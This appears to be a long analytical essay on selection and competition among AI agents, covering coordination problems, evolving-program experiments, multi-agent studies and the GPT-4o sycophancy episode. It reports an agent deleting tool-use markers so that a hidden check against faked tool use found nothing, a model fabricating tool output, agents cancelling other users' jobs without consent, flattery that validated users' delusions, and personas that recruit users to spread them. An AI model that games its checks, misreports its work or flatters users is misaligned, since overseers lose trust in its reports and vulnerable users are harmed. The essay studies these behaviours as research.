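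A world government could form gradually if international organisations gained the power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from countries that try to build weapons, but it can't force them to stop. A world government could also result from conquest, if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a modern power from 15% to 95%. This looks too high, because a country that gained as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain did would go from 15% to about 75%, though that might still be enough for conquest. Even much poorer countries could perhaps resist if they had nuclear weapons.

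Strong coordination doesn't always require a government. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by themselves. They divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. Each fisherman had a reason to watch for cheats, because a cheat would be fishing in his spot. Countries also restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Limiting agents that copy themselves would be harder, since a cheat might gain a decisive advantage before anybody noticed.

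A strong defensive advantage would let people ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would protect each group completely. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defence will be easier than attack in space, but he is less sure. It's hard to see how anyone could be confident about weapons that nobody has designed. People would also have to survive until defence became easy, so they would still face the problem of how to wait.

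### Whether AI systems could trust one another

Agreements can fail even when everyone would gain from them. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each. If both think the first has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and the second expects 30, so both would prefer any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 to a war. But if the first privately believes its chance is 90%, it will demand at least 80, while the second still won't offer more than 70, so they can end up fighting even if both are rational.

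Capable agents could share what they know, but this can be dangerous. A country might want to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack, but the proof might reveal where they are. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for proving a statement without revealing anything else, could help. But these proofs work on data, so somebody still has to make sure that the data describe the real forces.

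Even with full information, the countries might not trust each other to keep an agreement. If the stronger one receives 60% of the territory, it may use its new resources to demand the rest. To prevent this, each side could deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement, or they could jointly build robots that enforce the agreement automatically.

A 2015 programming contest showed how this could go wrong. Entrants had to write software that looked honest but would secretly help a country cheat in nuclear inspections. The winner changed how many bytes of data the program compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

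Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve these problems by showing one another their code. If an agent could prove that it would keep its promises, others could safely rely on it. This is plausible for a short program, but Assadi points out that large trained AI systems may be almost as hard to inspect as human brains. Another agent could read a system's billions of learned numbers and still be unable to predict what the system would do.

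Copies of one system would find it easier to coordinate, because they could confirm that their numbers match and test one another thoroughly. They would still need a way to verify which system a machine was running. Different systems might also redesign themselves to be easier to inspect if this let them make better deals. This is some reason to expect coordination among AI systems to improve, but technology might improve deception just as quickly.

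Even perfect coordination among AI systems would probably protect humans only if humans were still powerful when the systems made their agreement, or if at least some of the systems represented human interests.

### What Assadi's lower bound assumes

Assadi uses his three conditions to estimate how likely an evolutionary future is. In shortened form, his inequality is

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

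Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. For illustration only, suppose there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that strong coordination is then also missing, and a 50% chance that there is then no strong defensive advantage either. The bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

This bound holds only if competition is certain to prevail when all three conditions are absent. If there were a one in four chance that something else would restrain it, such as a widely shared dislike of growth, the bound would fall to about 16%. The true probability could also be higher than the bound, because a world government might allow harmful competition or eventually collapse. Assadi's probabilities apply only if humanity doesn't first die out or lose power to AI systems. If there were a 10% chance of that, the 21% would become about 19%.

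Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires very confident beliefs, but moderate confidence in each of the three conditions can be enough. Someone who gave each condition about a 78% chance, given that the others had failed, would end up with a bound of only about 1%. However, the same causes could make all three fail. For instance, if countries distrust one another too much to form a world government, they will probably also struggle to make a strong treaty. Estimates that ignore this connection will be too low.

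### Values that come to agree

Competition would matter less if the competitors wanted the same things. Greater wealth might help a little. People gain much more from a second house than from a hundred-and-first, so rich people may have less reason to risk a war. Assadi accepts that human psychology works this way but thinks it may not last. An agent that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would value each additional star as much as its first.

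People might also come to agree about what is good. Many political disagreements are partly about facts, and better research could settle some of the factual questions. There may also be moral truths that careful thinkers eventually discover. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares humanity to an expedition looking for an island. Everyone might learn to steer towards it, but they would have to find the right moral view and be motivated by it. Alternatively, a smaller group might reach it while others went elsewhere. That would depend on people with different aims making a bargain and keeping it, which raises the problems of trust again.

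### Becoming one unit of selection

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested a closer kind of shared interest, in which humans and AI might become a single unit of selection. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria that went through a similar change. After these bacteria moved inside another cell, they could reproduce only if it did, so they gained by helping it.

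Interests align in this way only if the partners depend on each other to reproduce. Suppose an AI assistant flatters its user, which increases sales to other people by 10% but reduces the number of copies that the user's children adopt by 20%. If 90% of its new copies come from sales and the rest pass from parents to children, flattery increases the total by 7%, so selection favours it. If only 10% come from sales, flattery reduces the total by 17%. Today's AI systems are much closer to the first case, because companies can give the same model to millions of unrelated people. An AI system's success therefore depends little on the success of any particular family.

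The unit could also be a company in which people and AI systems work together. Such a company would spread if it did well as a whole, whether or not its human members did. Being able to leave would give those members some protection, but after years of letting AI make decisions, they might no longer have the skills to work anywhere else.

Even a successful merger could leave people much worse off. Human mitochondria can't survive outside cells and have kept only 37 genes of their own, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Most cells in a human body leave no descendants beyond it, and many die when their death helps the body. People who became part of a larger unit might similarly belong to something very successful and survive in huge numbers, but lose the ability to make their own choices.

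Merging also doesn't end competition, because the combined units would compete with one another and with AI systems that had no human part. If the human part slowed a unit down, selection would favour units that reduced or replaced it. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers similarly give up one mental ability after another. A merger could therefore protect people only while the human part stayed useful or something stopped other units from discarding theirs.

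### What might be lost either way

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition could gradually destroy most of the future's potential value. The term would apply to a future that fell permanently far short of what was possible, even if it was still better than nothing.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that a nearly ideal future may be fragile, partly because its value could be the product of several factors. If a future scored 80% on each of five factors, it would have only about a third of the best possible value. On this view, competition could easily do enormous damage while leaving most things fairly good. If the factors were added instead, the same future would have 80% of the best possible value, which is much less worrying.

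Carlsmith thinks even a world of locusts might contain some good. Agents that build spaceships and fight intelligent rivals have to be intelligent themselves, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. The agents might also keep changing and form varied ecosystems. He compares feelings about such a world to how people feel about nature, which contains much beauty and much suffering. He still thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is too high to allow unrestrained competition.

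Preventing competition could lead to something worse, however, because a power strong enough to stop anyone from competing with it might also be strong enough to stop anyone from removing it. Past tyrannies lost wars, fell behind their neighbours or collapsed when a leader died. A global tyranny would have no neighbours to defeat or outpace it. AI could also help it outlast its leader, since the methods that preserve good goals can preserve a dictator's goals equally well, and machines could keep enforcing his orders.

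In a passage Assadi quotes, the economist Bryan Caplan adds that a global totalitarian state could survive stagnation. It might even be safer if it stagnated, since avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime. Its subjects would also have no example of a better life. Assadi also mentions Hanson's milder worry that any world government might slowly decay without competition to keep it working properly.

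A small risk of permanent tyranny can also become large over many centuries. If a free world government had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny each century, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. It could avoid this only if its safeguards became more reliable over time. That would mean making some rules permanent, and those rules could easily be mistaken. Leaving competition alone could also make a bad outcome permanent, because the agents that spread fastest could become impossible to remove.

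Bostrom argues for a singleton, but he warned that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent, and he treats what to promote now as a separate question. Assadi suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising than world government. He also questions how much anyone can do, because if competition overwhelms human choices, it may also overwhelm a deliberate attempt to stop it.

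For now, limits on particular dangers seem better than a world government. A treaty against agents that copy themselves without permission, with inspectors from several rival countries, would leave a would-be tyrant much less power to seize. It could also expire unless its members renewed it, which would let people correct a mistake. But it would leave most competition in place, and countries would be most tempted to abandon it when copying became most profitable.

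## Experiments with evolving programs and groups of AI agents

Experiments can show how programs behave when they copy themselves, or how AI agents behave when they have to share a resource. But researchers design the small world each experiment runs in, and that design may explain much of the result.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program himself. It had 80 instructions and only measured its own length, reserved some memory and copied itself there. The memory held 60,000 instructions. Once it was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, usually the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Programs varied because of random changes, mostly during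 copying.

Ray gave the programs no score and didn't choose which ones survived. Parasites, which relied on other programs' code to reproduce, typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In one case, a single changed bit made the marker at the start of a program's copying routine look like the marker at the end of the program. The program therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run one another's code, so it used a neighbour's copying routine. Because the offspring was shorter, it also needed less processor time for each copy.

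Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance to this parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite overcame it. Other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they kept control of its processor and used it to copy themselves. These programs drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Programs then evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control of the processor back. This cooperation let them shrink to 61 instructions. Cheats with only 27 instructions then settled between the cooperators and seized control of processors as it was passed between them.

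Ray thinks cooperation evolved because the programs were so closely related, which fits Hamilton's rule. The programs in Tierra couldn't plan or intend anything, so the experiment is good evidence that selection alone can produce both exploitation and defences against it.

Parasites also kept the population diverse. Ray ran 20 kinds of self-copying programs together with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds were left. When he added one kind of parasite, 16 kinds, including the parasite, survived a slightly longer run. Parasites need hosts nearby, so they do badly when their hosts become rare, which gives the hosts a chance to recover.

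Much of this depended on choices Ray made beforehand. He designed a language of just 32 instructions so that a randomly altered program would have a reasonable chance of working. He stopped programs from overwriting one another but let them read and run one another's code, which these parasites needed to exist. He set the mutation rates and the rule for sharing out processor time. Giving every program equal time favoured short programs, and many small parasites evolved. Under a rule that favoured long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Three populations died out, one of them after Ray raised the mutation rate.

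### Language models as programmers

Random changes ruin most programs written in an ordinary programming language, so Ray needed a special one. A language model can make changes that are much more likely to work. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a memory of about 8,000 cells and try to make one another crash. Unlike programs in Tierra, they can overwrite each other's code.

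The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. On average, its first attempts beat only 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors. Kumar and colleagues then picked one human-written warrior at a time, had the model modify its own warriors 1,000 times, and kept the versions that did best against that opponent. Between them, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 96% of the human-written ones. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28%, so most had specialized against a single opponent.

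To produce more general warriors, Kumar and colleagues set up an arms race in which each new warrior fought the previous winners. They ran it 96 times from different starting points. As the rounds went on, the warriors did better against human-written opponents they had never met, and one warrior beat 80% of them. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code didn't become more similar. This convergence was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs.

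An arms race can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Cycles were common when each warrior had to beat only the latest winner. Training against up to ten previous winners cut the number of cycles by 77%.

Core War gives warriors little reason to cooperate. In this experiment, the warriors still running at each moment split a fixed number of points. If two warriors both lasted the whole battle, each got 1 point, but if one crashed halfway through, the other got 1.5. Old winners also never changed in response to new ones, which made the race simpler than one between companies or species.

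### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that modify themselves. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

The experiment began with an archive containing one coding agent, made up of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and code that let it run commands and edit files. Only the code changed during the experiment. In each round, the system picked a parent from the archive. Agents were more likely to be picked if they had high test scores and few offspring. The parent read the records of its test attempts, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its code.

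The new agent then attempted ten programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and attempted more tasks, which gave a better estimate of its ability. The archive kept weak agents too, because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit particular lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

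When the best of many agents is picked by score, its score tends to overstate how good it is. But the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used to select it, so much of the improvement was probably real. Versions of the system without an archive, or in which the original agent made all the changes, improved less.

In a further experiment, one agent gamed the measure used to score it. Claude sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and even made up the tool's output. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't do this. The agents' code recorded special markers whenever they used a tool, and a hidden check looked for the same markers in Claude's ordinary text, which would mean it was faking a tool's use. One agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that recorded the markers, so the check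 had nothing to find. It did this despite an instruction not to change the markers. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67.

A system that picks parents by score would favour an agent that cheats. Hiding the checking code from the agents made cheating less common, but it didn't prevent this case.

People chose the tests, so this was breeding, as Boudry argued in reply to Müller and colleagues. The agents also couldn't copy themselves outside the experiment or change the rules for choosing parents. In Tierra, by contrast, a program's success depended on what it and its neighbours did. But the agent that deleted the markers had a trait its breeders never wanted, even though the experiment was small and they were watching it closely.

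Later systems have given agents more control. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Better methods of self-modification would speed up evolution, but the process would still be breeding as long as people decided what counted as success.

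### Generosity across generations

Agents can also inherit strategies instead of code. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 language-model agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives double. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but an agent that only receives does better still. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can't return a favour directly, but donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round and a little about how earlier partners had behaved.

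In the simplest theory, a policy of helping only those who help others can keep out free riders if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the recipient's reputation. This is much the same condition as for returned favours. Here the benefit *b* is twice the cost *c*, so donors would have to know the reputation more than half the time. But agents that help everybody do just as well while there are no free riders, and if these indiscriminate helpers become common, free riders can return.

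After 12 rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, and Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

Only the groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative on average. In the best run for each model, the average share that agents gave away rose by about 4% per generation with Claude and 1% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by nearly 2% with GPT-4o. One last-generation Claude agent planned to open by giving 62% of what it had, while a GPT-4o agent planned to give 6%.

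Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. In those two, agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. Small differences at the start may determine whether a group comes to cooperate, though five runs are too few to be confident.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish a recipient by giving up one unit of their own resources to remove two of the recipient's. This option made the Claude groups richer on average, although they used it in fewer than one in a thousand encounters. Gemini agents used it in about one in seven and became much poorer.

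It's unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This difference between new agents and survivors is part of transmission in the Price equation, and in Claude's case it could raise generosity even if generous agents had no advantage. To separate selection from transmission, researchers would have to test new agents against a group that stayed the same.

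These models are also old, and behaviour in one simple game may be weak evidence of behaviour in other situations. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, compares mechanisms that sustain cooperation in games of this kind. But Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) point out in *Worse Together* that it measures payoffs in a game rather than results for the people agents are meant to serve.

### When every user has an agent

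Paliskara and colleagues tested 77 situations in which several users needed the same limited resource. They compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. They used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

In one setting, 4 to 16 agents acting as researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, a single agent completed work worth 64% of the best possible total, while teams completed 30%, or 7% when their members couldn't send messages. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

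GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work, so anyone who judged agents only by total output might prefer the ones that interfere with other users' jobs.

The gap was smaller when four programmers' agents had to get changes into shared software before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, and the single agent achieved 92%. In a third setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the single agent honoured one user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents overrode that user's wishes in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs. The agent placing the order often hadn't read the message containing the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases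 and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

The last setting was a fully booked clinic, where patients' agents had to find urgent appointments by moving routine ones. Opus 5 teams both booked the urgent patient in time and found the displaced patient a new appointment in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. Clear instructions, such as never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the teams' figure to 95.3%. The agents had evidently been able to do the job but had the wrong priorities.

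Conflicts of interest can't explain all of these failures, because a single agent also benefits from seeing every request. Paliskara and colleagues also used AI judges to identify interference without consent, and didn't check those judgements against human ones.

### When nobody on the team checks

Agents can do worse in a group even when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. It tested five Claude models, typically about 30 times in each set-up.

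One task was to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

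Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model, wrote software that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Teams of more capable models were therefore not consistently safer or more dangerous.

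Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, so they noticed fewer dangerous mistakes, and they were less likely to fix the ones they did notice. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though this doesn't prove that they caused it. On the news task, these differences explained part of the gap for only one model.

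Having agents chat as a group or review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. Either measure alone gave uneven results. The written requirements seem to have made agents' decisions more cautious, but didn't lead them to test more.

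The safety score ignored cost, so software that treated every patient would have scored perfectly. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean better decisions, though missing a large share of sepsis cases is hard to defend.

In *Worse Together* and *Aligning AI Teams*, no agent left copies or passed on a strategy, so the experiments don't show whether selection over generations would spread the bad habits. They do show that well-behaved agents can produce bad results together even before selection changes them.

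### What made exploitation pay

Exploitation was most successful when nobody could respond effectively. Tierra's parasites used their neighbours' code, but declined when the neighbours evolved defences. In the donor game, agents could refuse to help selfish agents only if they knew which ones were selfish. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last decision, and nothing about earlier partners, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and the small increase among Gemini agents disappeared.

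Three models played the same donor game with very different outcomes, so the rules don't determine everything. How developers train a model probably matters as much as the situation they put it in. This is only a reasonable guess, because there have been few experiments and they differ in many ways.

None of the experiments tests competition between people and agents more capable than them. Some agents may well outdo most people at particular tasks, as the best Core War program did. But the experimenters could stop any run or change the rules, and no agent could take anything a person needed. A realistic test would be dangerous because people would have to give up that control.

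Researchers could come closer to answering this question by having strong models compete with much weaker ones that stand in for people. Vallinder and Hughes, like Srinivasan and colleagues, used the same model for every agent in a group, so neither study tested what happens when some agents are much more capable than others.

More capable agents would also be harder to study and contain. Zhang and colleagues could see how their agent had cheated by reading a short change to its code, but they might have missed a subtler trick by an agent that programmed better than they did. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer, the only place its programs could run, partly because he feared that programs evolving in a real machine's code could become viruses that were hard to eradicate. But agents built on language models use ordinary software, and Paliskara and colleagues cite a case in which a swarm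 of them hijacked a public wiki.

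## What is being selected in AI systems now in use

Nobody has as much control over the AI systems already in use as researchers have over an experiment, which they can end whenever they like. Developers, governments, business customers, ordinary users and people who modify models all help decide which systems spread, and they don't all want the same things.

### Who does the choosing

Developers are the first to choose among versions of a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. In training, a model answers prompts, OpenAI rates the answers, and the model changes so that highly rated answers become more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI then runs standard tests on the new version, has experienced staff talk to it, and gives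 it to a small number of users to see how they respond. In the Price equation's terms, the ratings act on transmission and the choice of which version to release is selection, and users' approval can affect both.

Businesses seem to choose largely by ability and price. In August 2026 the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. The same report attributed a jump in OpenAI's revenue to the launch of a new model, GPT-5.6. Businesses may still care about safety, but a company might need months to find out which of two agents is more honest, while it can compare their prices in a minute.

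People who modify open models can undo a developer's choices. Some retrain a model so that it no longer refuses requests, then share the result. The original developer can't take back weights it has published, so its preference for a cautious model may have little effect after release.

Governments can also select which models are used, by overruling a company that keeps its models on its own computers. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These decisions concerned particular models and were made within weeks.

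### How approval produced a flatterer

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as complimenting people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well on most of the standard tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, and it released the update because the trial users had liked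 it.

*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, published by The Decoder, summarises a less forgiving account from The New York Times. In that account, the winning version, known internally as HH, became the favourite because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, which would mean the trait spread because the company's checks couldn't detect it. But if the Times is right, people inside the company did detect it and were overruled because of growth figures, so better tests alone wouldn't have helped.

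Users' approval favoured flattery in GPT-4o, though hardly anyone would have asked for it. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. That was too few for a slight tendency to build up gradually, but a single update made the flattery obvious.

OpenAI corrected it quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also began adding tests for flattery to its launch checks and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model.

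The speed of this correction supports Boudry, who expects developers to respond to unwanted behaviour by retraining. He also cites sycophancy as a sign of how thoroughly people have domesticated AI systems, and flattery does come from excessive eagerness to please rather than rebellion. But the episode fits badly with his later claim, in *What Does AI Want?*, that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. HH reached everyone because it had pleased the people who tried it, probably in part through false reassurance, and this didn't require the model to have any interest in the result.

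The correction was also quick because the flattery was obvious and OpenAI controlled every copy. Less obvious problems lasted longer. The version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, and the Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Cases collected by journalists can't show how common such crises are, or how often the chatbot caused them. But a comparison based on users' approval could easily miss this kind of harm, because people may well give good ratings to a chatbot that keeps confirming their delusions, and return to it every day.

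In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may not help with attachment, which can leave people satisfied for a very long time.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI learned how strong this attachment was when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that the model lasted 641 days, the last 190 of them after GPT-5 replaced it as the default.

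Many of the protesters wanted to keep the model for reasons other than its features. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign, which used the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment, such as companionship, and about 13% said they depended on the model for practical purposes such as work. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found that people also disputed whether the newer models were adequate replacements and whether OpenAI had made its decisions fairly. Both studies covered only posts with the hashtag, so they can show why campaigners wanted the model but not how many users agreed with them.

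OpenAI (2026) justified the final retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates how many people wanted to use it, since most ChatGPT users don't pay and couldn't choose it. Still, the campaigners were a small minority, and they kept the model in use after OpenAI had first tried to withdraw it.

GPT-4o's users also influenced its successors. OpenAI writes that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it gave more personality and more adjustable warmth. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to reproduce the old model themselves. So the trait that users valued lasted longer than the model. In biology, a trait normally disappears when the last organism that carries it dies, but a developer can give an old model's manner to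 a new model with quite different weights.

This isn't necessarily bad. A chatbot can be warm without being dishonest, and some campaigners may have been right that the new models served them worse. OpenAI also found ways to limit the risks while GPT-4o remained available. From September 2025, its system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user had selected.

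Hendrycks argues that AI systems may last because they are hard to remove, and GPT-4o is a real though mild example. The model didn't have to plan anything, because its users campaigned to keep it. Their attachment delayed OpenAI by about six months, but the company still switched the model off. The attachment would have mattered much more if users had held copies of the weights, or if the model's behavior had been more dangerous than flattery.

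### Personas that users pass on

GPT-4o was also involved in the spread of chatbot characters that Adele Lopez (2025) called Spiral Personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She described them as claiming to be conscious and persuading their users to help create more of them. The name refers to their preoccupation with spirals and recursion.

Her reports follow roughly the same sequence. A user comes to believe that a persona has "awakened" in ChatGPT, often after pasting in a prompt someone else shared. The user then starts to post long manifestos that the persona has written. Many also share "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out similar personas, or "spores", longer files that describe one persona so that it can reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced something similar.

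Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase in early April. Nearly all of them seemed to begin with GPT-4o, though other models could sustain a persona once it had started. Activity fell noticeably in August, which she attributes to the removal of GPT-4o.

These case reports have serious weaknesses. Lopez searched Reddit and a few other sites by hand, without a defined sample, so her reports can't show how common the personas were. Her search was more likely to find people who posted constantly than those who lost interest after a day. She judged for herself which cases were harmful, and often had to guess which model a user had been talking to. The explanation for the decline is also doubtful, because OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. Users suspected that the restored version was weaker, but the fashion may have been fading, or websites may have got better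 at removing the posts.

One reader objected that Lopez had described what people did without explaining what they believed. Somebody who thinks a conscious being is in distress has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, so the behaviour might be misguided kindness rather than anything like an infection. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host is happy to spread it. Her reply doesn't really remove the need to explain the behaviour by people's beliefs, but the two accounts are compatible. If people help beings they think are suffering, then texts that convince them of suffering will spread further than texts that don't, whether or not anything is suffering.

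Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that what gets copied is the pattern of text that produces a persona, not the persona itself, just as a virus spreads and a cough is its symptom. A persona could therefore sincerely want peace and friendship while the text behind it spread by taking over people's time. Judging personas by how kind they seem wouldn't reveal this.

Douglas also makes testable predictions. A text that spreads through a long private relationship depends on the user staying well enough to continue it, while one that spreads through public posts can do more damage and still spread, because it needs the user only until the posts are online. If selection is strong, distinct kinds of persona should develop for these different routes. He wrote that it would count against strong selection if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026.

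The period that Lopez covers may have been too short for much selection. If each round of passing on a text took two weeks, about nine rounds would have fit between early April and early August. A text with a 5% advantage per round would have gained only about 55% on its rivals, while one with a 50% advantage would have gained 38-fold. So selection could have sorted very catchy texts from dull ones, but it couldn't have refined them much. Users and chatbots also rewrote the texts on purpose, which may explain more of the change than selection does.

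### What the market has rewarded

ChatGPT's history gives some support to the fear that competition erodes safety. According to the Times, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, citing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Users weren't connecting emotionally with GPT-5, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. It brought back a warmer tone that same month. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly agreeable update six months earlier, so competition was pushing it back towards at least part of the behaviour that had caused problems.

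Will Rinehart argues that competition has mostly made AI models better behaved. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, he reasons that companies under pressure to release new models also have a strong incentive to build better tools for controlling how those models behave. His main evidence comes from Petri, an AI auditor that holds realistic conversations with another model to try to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Over 2025, the scores for bad behaviour fell substantially at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress, even as their models became more capable.

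This is decent evidence that fierce competition and improving behaviour can go together, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart notes that Elon Musk's company xAI was "a different story altogether", though it was competing in the same market. Differences in what the companies' leaders and staff cared about might explain the results at least as well.

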